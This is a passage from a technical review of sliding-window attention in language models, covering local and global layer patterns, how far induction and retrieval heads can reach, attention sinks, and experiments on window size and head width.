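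Random controls for ablation should match the layers of the chosen heads as well as their number. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which compares attention heads in 17 models with human brain recordings, uses five random orders as its reference for cumulative ablation. These match the number of heads but not their layers, so if the chosen heads are mostly in early layers and the random ones are spread across all layers, part of the difference in damage may be due to the layers. In a GQA model, the control should also match how the heads are distributed across groups. Fifty random query heads in Qwen3-8B would fall into about 47 different groups, so nearly every affected group would keep three working heads. Fifty heads chosen for their importance might include every head in a dozen groups, leaving none in those groups to compensate.

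The heads' scores also depend on the prompts. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* scored Qwen's heads when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.49, though that estimate rests on nine examples of reasoning.

To compare MHA with GQA, researchers should zero query-head outputs in both models and report the result as a number of heads and as a share of all heads. If they also want to measure the effect of losing a KV head, the fair comparison is with removing $r$ heads together from one layer of the MHA model. For example, zeroing one shared value in Qwen2.5-7B should be compared with removing seven heads at once from a layer of Pythia-6.9B, and the sets of seven tested should include the most damaging one that a search can find.

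## Sliding-window attention: what a head with a limited view can do

GQA changes what heads share, but every query head can still attend to any earlier token. In a sliding-window attention (SWA) layer, a token can attend only to the last $w$ tokens, including itself. The layer masks older tokens just as it masks future ones.

### The mask

Models implement the window by adding a mask to the attention scores before the softmax. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) defines it as a matrix with the entries

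$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i-w < j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly 0. For the text *red kite over red*, written S A B C A as before, and a window of 3, the mask is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 0 & 0 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \cdot & \cdot \\ \cdot & 0 & 0 & 0 & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

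where each row is an attending position, each column is a position it might attend to, and a dot stands for $-\infty$. Full attention would have zeros in the whole lower left triangle. The last row belongs to the second *red*, which can attend to *kite*, *over* and itself, but not to the first *red* or the start token.

Nothing else in the attention formula changes. In *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026), the output is still a weighted average of values, with both sums starting at the edge of the window. With positions numbered from 0 and $s_{ij}$ for the score, the weights are

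$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=\max(0,\,i-w+1)}^{i} \exp(s_{ik})} .$$

With SWA, the layer is still a sum of heads, and each head has the same QK and OV circuits. The window adds a hard limit on distance. A head's weights may match *red* with *red* perfectly, but the earlier *red* gets no attention if it is outside the window. SWA can be combined with GQA because the mask acts on scores and the sharing acts on keys and values.

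Some descriptions count the $w$ *previous* tokens plus the current one. For example, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) limits attention to positions $i-2048$ through $i$, which is 2,049 tokens. This one-token difference matters only when testing the exact edge of a window.

Windows reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. For a text of $N$ tokens, the number of comparisons grows with $Nw$ instead of $N^2$, and the layer's KV cache stops growing after $w$ tokens. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) credits the method to Longformer, a 2020 model for long documents, while *You Only Cache Once* credits a 2019 paper on sparse transformers. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, used a window of 4,096 tokens in every layer.

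### Local and global layers in current models

Most current models with SWA use it in only some of their layers. These local layers alternate with global layers, whose heads can attend to all the preceding text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) traces its version of this arrangement to GPT-3. The patterns below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and from *Olmo 3* (2025) and *ZGCM-1* (2026) for two other open models.

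| Model | Year | Window in local layers | Local to global layers | Share of layers that see everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 4,096 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 1,024 | 5 to 1 | about 17% |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 128 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | 4,096 | 3 to 1 | about 25% |
| ZGCM-1 | 2026 | 128 | 27 to 5 | 16% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2026 | 2,048 | 3 to 1 | 25% |

The text of *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives three local layers for each global one, but its architecture table shows only two. Three is more likely, because the model's 52 layers divide evenly into blocks of four but not blocks of three. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the ratio of 5 to 1, except in the smallest model, where it is 4 to 1.

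These ratios mean that a large share of a model's heads can't take part directly in long-distance copying. The larger gpt-oss model has 2,304 query heads (36 layers of 64), and half of them can't attend to anything more than 127 tokens back.

Sliding-window attention saves a lot of memory. If Muse Glimmer has 13 global layers, its cache for $2^{17}$ tokens takes about 1.6 GiB for the global layers and 78 MiB for all 39 local ones. With full attention in every layer, the cache would take 6.5 GiB.

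Local and global layers often differ in more than window size. In Gemma 3, rotary embeddings rotate much more slowly in the global layers, which helps heads there compare distant tokens. Muse Glimmer uses rotary embeddings only in its local layers, so its global layers depend on the local ones for information about word order. In the three larger Gemma 4 models, the global layers also use the keys as values. For an induction head in such a layer, a single vector at *kite* has to contain both the information that the previous token was *red*, which the head uses to find the position, and the identity of *kite*, which it copies. An ordinary head has separate key and value vectors for these.

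### What perplexity can't show about windows

Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 3 design by training text-only models with different layer patterns and measuring their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity barely changed with the ratio of local to global layers, even at seven to one. In two models with 2 billion parameters, one with a ratio of one to one and the other three to one, the window could also shrink a great deal without affecting perplexity. At 32,000 tokens, the cache of a model with only global layers added 60% to the memory the model itself needed, compared with less than 15% for a model with three local layers per global one and a window of 1,024 tokens.

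These tests show that the models predict ordinary text about equally well on average. But a model could lose all its long-distance copying with little change in perplexity, because perplexity averages over all tokens and recent text is usually enough to predict the next one. For example, if one token in a thousand depends on something thousands of tokens back, and failing to find it adds 5 nats to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. A perplexity of 10 would then become 10.05.

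Every hybrid model in the comparison also kept some global layers. The flat curves may mean that a few global layers are enough to handle long-range dependencies, or that the test text had very few such dependencies. We can't tell from the curves which heads handled them.

Results on direct tests of retrieval vary far more. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 3 27B scored 13.5 and Gemma 4 31B scored 66.4 on a test with eight items hidden in 128,000 tokens, though both models have five local layers per global layer. The models also differ in many other ways, including a mode in which the newer one reasons before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention design. But it does show that the layer ratio alone is a poor guide to how well a model retrieves.

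### How far back an induction head can reach

For induction, the limit follows directly from the mask. With a repetition period of $P$, an induction head has to attend $P-1$ tokens back, and the oldest token in its window is $w-1$ tokens back. The head can therefore attend to its target only if

$$P - 1 \le w - 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P \le w .$$

In the matrix above, $P$ and $w$ are both 3, and *kite* is just inside the window of the second *red*. The first *red* is outside that window, but the induction step still works because the previous-token head has copied information about it to *kite*. With a window of 2, *kite* would also be outside, and no head in the layer could do the induction step. The duplicate detector described earlier has to attend to the first *red* itself, $P$ tokens back, so it needs a window of at least $P+1$.

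A previous-token head attends only one position back, so it needs a window of only two tokens. Every local layer in the table can contain one, and its output stays in the residual stream, where a later global head can use it as part of its key. In a model that starts with five local layers, as Gemma 3 does, the previous-token head could be in any of those five and the induction head in the sixth. In Muse Glimmer, the local layers are the more natural place for a previous-token head, because the global heads have no rotary signal for identifying which token is one step back.

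The other induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, needs both of its heads in global layers to work over long distances. The earlier head has to attend to the previous copy of the current token, which takes a window of $P+1$, and the later head has to attend to the token after that copy, which takes a window of $P$. In a model that mixes local and global layers, long-distance induction therefore requires fewer global heads with K-composition, because the previous-token head can be local.

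$P$ is the distance to the *nearest* earlier occurrence that has the right continuation. If a novel repeats a character's full name on every page, a head with a window of 1,024 tokens can complete the name throughout the book by copying from the latest mention. It can't copy from a quotation that last appeared 50 pages earlier. In gpt-oss, the local heads can continue patterns that repeat within about a paragraph. A test with a short repetition period therefore can't distinguish a sliding-window head from a full-attention head.

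The same restriction applies to retrieval heads. A retrieval head in a local layer can't directly fetch an item more than $w-1$ tokens before the position where the answer is written.

### Five hops to cover 20,000 tokens

A common reply is that depth makes up for a narrow window. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* gives the usual version, in which a token can receive information from $lw$ tokens back after $l$ layers. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the exact figure. Before any attention, a position contains information about its own token only, so its reach is $R_0 = 0$. Each layer lets it read from positions up to $w-1$ tokens back, which have a reach of their own, so

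$$R_{l+1} = R_l + (w-1), \qquad R_L = L(w-1).$$

With a window of 4,096 tokens, each layer can move information at most 4,095 tokens. Moving it 20,000 tokens takes at least five layers, since $20{,}000 / 4{,}095 \approx 4.9$. A model with 32 such layers has a theoretical reach of $32 \times 4{,}095 = 131{,}040$ tokens.

As DeLise and Cromelin stress, this describes where information *could* come from, and a path of this kind is very different from a lookup. Suppose a text gives a locker code at position 1,000 and asks for it at position 21,000. In a global layer, a head at the question compares its query with the key at position 1,000 and copies the code from there, so the code doesn't have to be moved forward earlier.

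If every layer uses a sliding window, the code has to travel in steps, for instance from position 1,000 to 5,000, 9,000, 13,000, 17,000 and finally 21,000, moving up at least one layer each time. But the model computes position 5,000 using only the text up to that point, so the later question about the locker can't affect what is stored there. Some head at that position must still copy the code from among the 4,096 tokens in view, and heads at 9,000, 13,000 and 17,000 must do the same. The question's query can only be compared with what these relay positions stored.

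Storage is a related problem. To retain everything from the last 20,000 tokens, each position in a 4,096-token window would have to carry information about roughly four older tokens as well as its own, which may be feasible. At 131,000 tokens, the number of older tokens per position rises to 31. It keeps growing with the text while the cache stays the same size, so the model must either compress the earlier text or predict which parts will matter and keep those.

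There are also reasons to think information fades along the way. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) says the effective reach grows much more slowly than the number of layers and favours recent tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach on the order of one window regardless of depth, because attention dilutes the information and residual connections make distant contributions decay exponentially. But if a head learned to single out one kind of item and pass it on with little dilution, that item could travel further than these averages suggest. This would need to be tested in trained models.

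### What windowed models retrieve

Early evidence came from Mistral 7B. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the model's first version, which used sliding windows in every layer, failed the needle test, in which a model has to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Version 0.2 switched to full attention and passed. This fits the argument above, since the question comes only after the text. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the two versions may also differ in their training and in the length of text they were built for.

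DeLise and Cromelin tested the same first version and found that it *can* relay information under easier conditions. They ran five models with a cache of 512 tokens in every layer, dropping the oldest token at each step. In their simplest test, the prompt announces a secret code, gives it as a single token, continues with filler and then asks for the code. The model has to give the right token a higher logit than three alternatives, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy when the code has just become inaccessible to the final step. It also shows accuracy in a variant with a longer announcement, where the code is eight tokens further back.

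| Model | Just out of reach | Eight tokens further, longer announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

When the models instead processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, accuracy was about at chance once those tokens no longer included the code. So the cached keys and values of later tokens must have contained information about the code. The two models whose published designs include windows did best, which suggests that training with windows teaches a model to relay information. DeLise and Cromelin rightly treat this as only a hint, because the five models differ in size, training and much else.

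In a harder test, the prompt first specifies the marker that the secret code will follow. Filler comes next, then the marker and the code, then enough filler to put the code 32 to 256 tokens beyond the cache. When the first stretch of filler was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When it was at least as long as the window, the announcement of the marker had to be relayed too, and the averages fell to 62.9% and 39.9%. The other three models stayed close to chance.

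These conditions remove the main difficulty of the relay. The announcement marks the code as important before or just as it appears, so the model can prioritize carrying it through the positions that follow. Choosing among four candidates also requires only two bits of information, and the code has to make at most two hops. A needle test doesn't indicate in advance which fact will be needed, and a long document may contain hundreds of facts that someone could ask about. The Mistral results are therefore compatible, because the first version can carry forward something it has been told to remember and still fail to find a detail that turns out to matter later.

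Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested retrieval in RecurrentGemma by switching off attention. The model has two recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size summary as they move through the text, for each attention layer, which has a window of 2,048 tokens. The models had to repeat a sentence hidden in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions scored 0% when attention was switched off while they wrote their answers. Giving them the text and the question twice didn't help, even though the recurrent layers had already seen the question by the second reading.

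Michalak and Abreu also hid selected tokens from attention in the smaller version, separately while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the answer.

| Visible while reading | Visible while answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 50.3% |
| Everything | Everything except the hidden sentence | 3.7% |
| Everything except the hidden sentence | Everything | 63.0% |
| Everything | Only the hidden sentence | 85.7% |

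Almost all successful retrieval depended on attending directly to the sentence while answering. The success rate was 3.7% when the model could use only traces left in the cache or the recurrent layers. Michalak and Abreu conclude from the pattern of successes that some information about the sentence survives after it leaves the window. If the text lengths and positions were evenly spaced, the sentence was outside the window in slightly under a fifth of the prompts. Even if every success without direct attention came from those prompts, the traces would have been enough in only about one in five of them.

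The same estimate shows that the window can't be the main cause of the model's poor normal score. The model scored only 50.3%, although the hidden sentence was in view in more than four fifths of the prompts. The score rose to 85.7% when the model could attend only to that sentence, so distraction by other tokens was apparently the bigger problem. A low score on a needle test is therefore weak evidence about windows unless the results are broken down by distance. This also applies to the Mistral anecdote.

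Models with global layers don't need to relay information through several windowed layers, since one global head can attend directly to a distant token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* finds that global layers do most of the long-range retrieval. In hybrids of windowed attention and recurrent layers, *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) finds that training with shorter windows improves retrieval from texts longer than those seen in training.

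### Losing sight of the first token

Sliding windows also hide the first token from positions far enough into the text, which matters because heads commonly use that token as an attention sink. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. In trained models, the unneeded attention commonly goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If $A_{i0} \approx 1$ and $v_0 \approx 0$, the head writes almost nothing, so attending to the sink effectively switches the head off.

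Sinks are very common. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, counted the heads that give at least 30% of their attention, on average, to the start token. In the middle layers of six models, the share of such heads rose to nearly 100%, at the depth where the start token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. In Llama 3 8B, an MLP in the first layer causes this growth, and removing its contribution to the start token eliminated the sinks throughout the model.

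Heads that matter for copying also use attention sinks. Wu and colleagues found that when a model hallucinates an answer instead of retrieving it, its retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token. Scherlis's idealised rule for an induction head, described earlier, also sends attention to the first token when there is no match.

In a local layer, only the first $w$ positions can attend to the first token, which is the attention sink. With gpt-oss's window of 128, 98.7% of positions in a 10,000-token text cannot attend to it. Adding windows to a model trained with full attention makes its output much worse as soon as the text is longer than the window. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* describes the standard fix, which is to keep the first four tokens permanently visible and use the other $w-4$ places for recent tokens. DeLise and Cromelin's cache dropped the first tokens, so losing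 the sink may partly explain why Llama and Qwen did worse than the models trained with windows.

A model trained with windows can learn another way to switch heads off. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned number $b_h$ in the denominator of its softmax,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})},$$

so its weights can add up to much less than 1. If $b_h$ is 8 and all 128 visible tokens score 0, the head gives them only 4% of its attention in total. If one of them scores 12, that token gets 98%. A local induction head in gpt-oss can therefore stay quiet until it finds a match, with no first token in view.

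Even so, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on the start token in gpt-oss, whose strength rose and fell from layer to layer. They suggest this may reflect the alternating layers, because heads in local layers have less access to the start token. That is plausible, but whether the window can explain the pattern depends on the length of the text. In a text of $T$ tokens, at most $w$ positions can attend to the start token in a local layer, so a head's average attention to it can't exceed $w/T$. With a window of 128, no local head can reach the 30% threshold once the text is longer than 426 tokens, and this limit would be enough to explain the alternation. In a text shorter than 128 tokens, every position sees the start token, so the window can't explain the alternation. For the larger gpt-oss model, they used a single school maths problem, and such problems are often only one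 or two hundred tokens long. Repeating the measurement at 100 and at 1,000 tokens would test the explanation.

When the usual attention sink is outside the window, Gemma 4's local layers seem to use other tokens within the window as sinks. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave the model an image followed by a question, with the usual sink too far back for these layers to reach. In those layers, a few image tokens received 63% to 81% of the attention to the image, although they weren't part of the object the question was about. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted into the window, a third to a half of the question's attention moved back to the text, and attention to the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds.

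Unlike a normal sink, these substitutes have values of ordinary size, and they dominate what attention writes in their layers. So when a head in a local layer attends strongly to a token, the token may be relevant to what the head computes, or it may only be absorbing spare attention. The size of the token's value can't distinguish these cases, as it can with a normal sink.

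## Where long-distance copying happens when local and global layers are mixed

In a model that mixes local and global layers, a head can copy directly from beyond the window only if it is in a global layer. Windows may also change what the global layers learn, because all the layers train together on one loss, which puts less pressure on the global layers to learn anything the local layers can already predict. If windows don't have this second effect, the global layers would contain the same induction and retrieval heads as a model without windows, and older findings would apply to them unchanged.

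In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch to study this. Their hybrids alternate global layers with either local layers, whose window is 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three kinds of recurrent layer. They also trained all-global models. They compared the three windows at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million non-embedding parameters. At 477 million, they trained only the all-global model and hybrids with the 128-token window. The attention layers use GQA with two KV heads, and the training texts were up to about 16,000 tokens long.

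### Distant information enters through the global layers

To detect long-distance copying, Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. To find these tokens, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on each government report twice, once with the full context and once with only the nearby text. A token counts if the full context lowers its loss by more than 2 nats and the resulting loss is below 2 nats. On average, only 78 of a report's roughly 13,300 tokens (0.6%) qualify, so ordinary perplexity can hide a large failure on them.

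The first test used the 104-million-parameter models after about 100 billion tokens of training. At test time, either the global layers or all the other layers were limited to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the global layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the others barely changed it.

In the hybrids with local layers, the limit affects only the global layers, because the local windows are at most 2,048 tokens anyway. The local layers could still relay information from one window to the next, but evidently they relayed little that helped. The limit also hides the first token, which heads often use as a sink. Losing that token is unlikely to explain the damage, since every attention head in these models has a learned sink term like the one in gpt-oss.

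The second test located the layers where distant information reaches the last token. Qiao and colleagues hid one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and ended the prompt with a question about it. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the number from the last token's residual stream after that layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for the middle layers of the 18-layer models, with layers numbered from 0.

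| Layer | Window of 128 | Window of 512 | Window of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (local) | 12.6% | 12.2% | 29.0% |
| 7 (global) | 39.2% | 22.6% | 34.2% |
| 8 (local) | 33.1% | 28.3% | 32.6% |
| 9 (global) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| 10 (local) | 61.5% | 78.6% | 66.2% |
| 11 (global) | 75.8% | 87.3% | 72.8% |
| 12 (local) | 69.1% | 81.4% | 64.6% |
| 13 (global) | 85.0% | 75.6% | 61.4% |

The classifier's accuracy rises sharply only at global layers and mostly falls at local layers. The number may still be present in the model after a drop, since the classifier can only detect information in linear form.

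One local layer does help. At layer 8, with a window of 512, accuracy rises from 22.6% to 28.3%, although the number is usually far outside the window in a text this long. Earlier tokens in the question probably receive the number through global layer 7, and a local head then copies it from them to the last token. A local head can therefore contribute to long-distance retrieval without attending to the hidden item.

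In the all-global model, accuracy rises from 16.5% to 47.7% at layer 9 and to 95.3% at layer 10. The windowed models also make their largest gain at layer 9. So in these models, retrieval happens at about the same depth with or without windows, but windows confine it to the global layers around that depth.

### Larger windows delay retrieval heads

Window size hardly affected ordinary loss, but it did affect how quickly the models learned long-distance prediction. Qiao and colleagues found that LongPPL was much worse early in training with the 2,048-token window than with the smaller ones, but the gap shrank later. They call the delay "Large-Window Laziness".

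They traced it to retrieval heads in the 104-million-parameter models. In each model, they picked the two global heads that attended most to a hidden item after about 21 billion training tokens, then examined those heads in earlier snapshots. In the model with the 2,048-token window, the heads' attention stayed spread out for longer, and their query and key weights approached their final values more slowly. That model also had noticeably fewer heads that attended strongly to the hidden item.

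Separate runs of 4,000 steps tracked the gradient on the query weights of the best retrieval head. With the largest window, this head received little effective training until about step 1,500. Other heads in the same model showed no such delay, so the model wasn't learning more slowly overall.

The explanation is that local layers take away part of the training signal. Let $s_{ij}$ be a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, and let $o_i = \sum_k A_{ik} v_k$ be its weighted average of values. The gradient on the score is

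$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} .$$

The last factor is small when the rest of the model already predicts the next token well. Suppose a name repeats after 1,000 tokens. With a window of 2,048, a local induction head can complete the name, so a global head that learned to do the same would reduce the loss very little. With a window of 128, the local layers can't reach the earlier name, so a global head that finds it reduces the loss more.

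Qiao and colleagues estimated how much signal lies outside each window by measuring how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's logits at the end of long documents respond to small changes in earlier tokens. The response was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back, then fell to a flat baseline. A 2,048-token window therefore covers most of the useful range.

This measurement is only a rough guide to the training signal because it comes from a much larger model without windows and sums the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary instead of tracking the correct token's logit. If there is almost no signal beyond 2,048 tokens, heads that retrieve from 10,000 tokens back must have learned mainly from shorter distances. A head that matches content could plausibly generalise this way, but the experiment didn't test this.

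They also traced very few heads. They looked for retrieval heads only in global layers, though local layers could have them too, so the result is about when these heads form, not where. They didn't measure induction heads. If their explanation is right, a model with large windows should have more of its induction heads in local layers, and its global ones should form later. Scoring every head on repeated random tokens during training would test this.

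It is also unclear how much the delay matters after long training. The LongPPL gap nearly closed, but the classifiers in the table above come from the longest training runs, and the best accuracy with the 2,048-token window was still 72.8%, compared with 85.0% and 87.3% for the smaller windows. The comparison with the all-global model changes with model size. On eight needle tests at 104 million parameters, the hybrid with a 128-token window averaged 49.6% and the all-global model averaged 36.0%. At 477 million parameters, the hybrid averaged 65.9% and the all-global model 67.1%. The larger models had seen only about a fifth as many tokens per parameter, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

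Most current models have a smaller proportion of global layers than these hybrids. The smallest models did worse on LongPPL with three local layers per global layer than with one, but the difference disappeared as the models grew. The smallest model has only ten layers, so a three-to-one ratio leaves it with two or three global layers in which retrieval heads could form.

### Other studies of window size

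Larger models show a similar effect. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters, mostly hybrids of local and recurrent layers. Some instead alternated local and global attention, and larger windows lowered those models' accuracy on needle tests with texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The models had trained on 16,000-token texts, so unfamiliar length alone doesn't explain the drop.

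Their best evidence for the training explanation comes from the hybrids with recurrent layers. In 7-billion-parameter models, they chose the window size at random for each batch, 128 tokens three quarters of the time and 2,048 otherwise, then fixed it at 2,048 for the last tenth of training.

| Window in training | Window in testing | Average on needle tests |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 34.8% |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 29.5% |
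| Random, then 2,048 | 2,048 | 37.9% |

The models in the last two rows are tested with the same window, but the one trained partly with a short window retrieves better. So a wide window harms retrieval during training, by removing the need for the other layers to learn it over long distances. The experiment supports this general explanation more than the claim about retrieval heads, because Cabannes and colleagues didn't look at individual heads and the other layers here are recurrent.

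The results are less consistent in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a Microsoft and Stanford paper that introduces a hybrid called SambaY. It tests windows from 64 to 2,048 tokens in four designs with a billion parameters each, using a phone book of 1,850 names and numbers that fills a 32,000-token context. The best window was 256 tokens for an ordinary transformer with three local layers per global one. For the three designs that also have recurrent layers, the best windows were 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

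These results also show that a larger window isn't reliably better, but the smallest isn't always best either. If a window's only effect were to take training signal away from the global layers, the 64-token window should have scored best. The task doesn't need a larger window, because a phone book entry is only about 18 tokens long. The SambaY paper suggests instead that small windows make local patterns easier to learn and reduce attention sinks, which speeds up learning when long training texts are scarce. The results can't distinguish this explanation from Qiao and colleagues'. Scores on this test also vary by around 5 percentage points, so small differences between windows mean little.

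Liu, He and Qiu (2026) report a more serious qualification in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*. They trained models in the usual industrial way, first on short texts (4,000 tokens) and then on longer ones (32,000). Before the second stage, hybrids with short windows did better on texts longer than those in training. In the second stage, however, enlarging the window improved results. Liu and colleagues describe the short-window models as caught in a "short-context learning trap", because they gained less from the long texts than hybrids with recurrent layers did.

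Qiao and colleagues trained on 16,000-token texts from the start, which they acknowledge differs from the usual recipe. Their evidence for short windows is therefore strongest for the first stage of training, and it doesn't establish that developers should keep windows short while extending a model's context.

### Wider heads in the global layers

Head width, like window size, affects retrieval heads in global layers. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) varied the width of the global heads while keeping a 512-token window and three local layers per global layer. When they doubled the width, they halved the number of heads, so the KV cache stayed the same size. Four query heads shared each KV head throughout.

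Each model was trained on 4,096-token texts, then on much longer texts of up to 262,144 tokens. The table shows scores for models with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The scores cover 13 long-context tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Width of global heads | Global query heads | Retrieval heads after short texts | Retrieval heads after long texts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
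| 128 | 96 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads stays roughly the same while the total number of global heads falls by three quarters, so the share of global heads that do retrieval rises from about 7% to 26%. That share is a poor measure of how a model's retrieval is organised unless head width is also reported.

Most of the final retrieval heads already existed after training on 4,096-token texts. They can only have learned from moderate distances, which helps fill the gap in the explanation above. Tokui and colleagues also froze all the attention matrices during training on the long texts. The models with 512-wide heads still improved by 7.4 points, while those with 128-wide heads didn't improve at all. Training the attention matrices as well added only about 2 points at every width. Much of the adaptation to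 long texts therefore seems to happen in the rest of the network, which changes what existing heads receive and what later layers do with their output.

The scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7.8 points at width 128 and 5.9 at width 512. But single runs of models with 3 billion parameters show the same pattern, with scores of 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9.

Wide queries and keys seem to matter more than wide values. Models with 512-wide queries and keys but 128-wide values scored 37.8, and those with the reverse scored 31.3. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that wider keys distinguish tokens with less noise. But wider heads may also have more unrotated dimensions, in which distance doesn't affect a match. The global heads apply rotary embeddings to only 64 dimensions. If that number is the same at every width, a 128-wide head has 64 unrotated dimensions and a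 512-wide head has 448, which could explain part of the benefit. Rotating the same fraction of dimensions at every width would separate the two effects.

### Retrieval heads and Gemma 3's layer pattern

Gema and colleagues looked for retrieval heads in local layers as well as global ones, which neither Qiao and colleagues nor Tokui and colleagues did, because their Logit-Contribution Scoring covers every head in a model. The score measures how much a head raises the logit of the answer. Two of the six models they tested are Gemma 3 models. They describe the highest-scoring heads as mostly late in the network, but they don't compare the heads' positions with the pattern of local and global layers.

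In Gemma 3, every sixth layer is global and the rest are local. Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, so its global layers, counting from 0, are 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47. Its top ten heads are in layers 0, 35, 41 and 47, all of which are global except layer 0. Only 8 of the 48 layers are global, so three layers picked at random would all be global about 0.3% of the time.

Where the top-ten heads appear therefore depends partly on which layers are global. None of the ten local layers between layers 35 and 47 contains a top-ten head, although they are just as late. Depth also matters, because the three global layers with top-ten heads are the last three of the eight. Windows can't explain this effect of depth, because the top heads of the Qwen3 models are also near the end and those models have no local layers. The scoring method's bias towards late layers may contribute to it.

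The larger model, Gemma-3-27B, fits the same pattern, although the evidence is thinner. Its top ten KV groups lie between layers 41 and 53, both of which are global. Gema and colleagues also scored this model with a tuned lens, a learned correction for the processing that later layers apply to a head's output. This identified two more heads much earlier in the model, heads 26 and 27 in layer 11, which is also global. Each layer has 32 query heads and 16 KV heads, so these two share a KV head. Two heads picked at random from the same layer would do so with a probability of 1 in 31. One pair can't settle whether sharing a KV head makes heads alike, but it is worth checking for such pairs when counting heads by group.

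Layer 0 is the exception because it is local, with a window of 1,024 tokens. The texts in this test were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. If the lengths and the positions of the hidden sentence were evenly spread, the sentence would fall within layer 0's window from the answer position in about 40% of the prompts. In the rest, heads in layer 0 could not attend to it from that position.

Even when such a head can attend to the sentence, it has very little information to use. No earlier layer has moved information between positions, so each key and value reflects a single token, and the query reflects only the last token of the prompt. The head can attend to a type of word, such as names, and raise the logits of the names it finds, but it can't determine which name answers the question or perform induction.

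In causal patching tests of single heads, the layer-0 heads didn't stand out. Gema and colleagues suggest that the heads' direct effect on the logits may be an artifact that later layers cancel, or that other heads may compensate when a layer-0 head is changed. A simple additional check is to calculate the scores separately for prompts with the sentence inside and outside the window, which covers the last 1,024 tokens. If the layer-0 heads score highly only when the sentence is inside the window, they are copying nearby words and have no part in long-distance retrieval.

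The heads that rank highest in causal patching are in layers 35 to 45 of Gemma-3-12B, mostly near layer 41. Layer 45 is local, but this doesn't contradict the pattern, because patching can also pick out a local head that passes on information that a global head has already retrieved. The local layer in the classifier test seems to do this.

Similar positions in OLMo-3.1-32B would reveal much less about windows. Its local layers have a 4,096-token window, so they can reach the hidden sentence in nearly all of these prompts. Prompts have to be much longer than the window for a head's position to show whether retrieval depends on global layers.

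The layer pattern also affects the random control. Gema and colleagues compared their chosen heads with heads picked uniformly from the whole model. In Gemma-3-12B, only about 8 of 50 such heads would be in global layers. Removing the random heads may do little harm because most of them couldn't attend to the sentence in most prompts. A stricter control would include as many global-layer heads as the chosen set.

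### Global layers without position encoding

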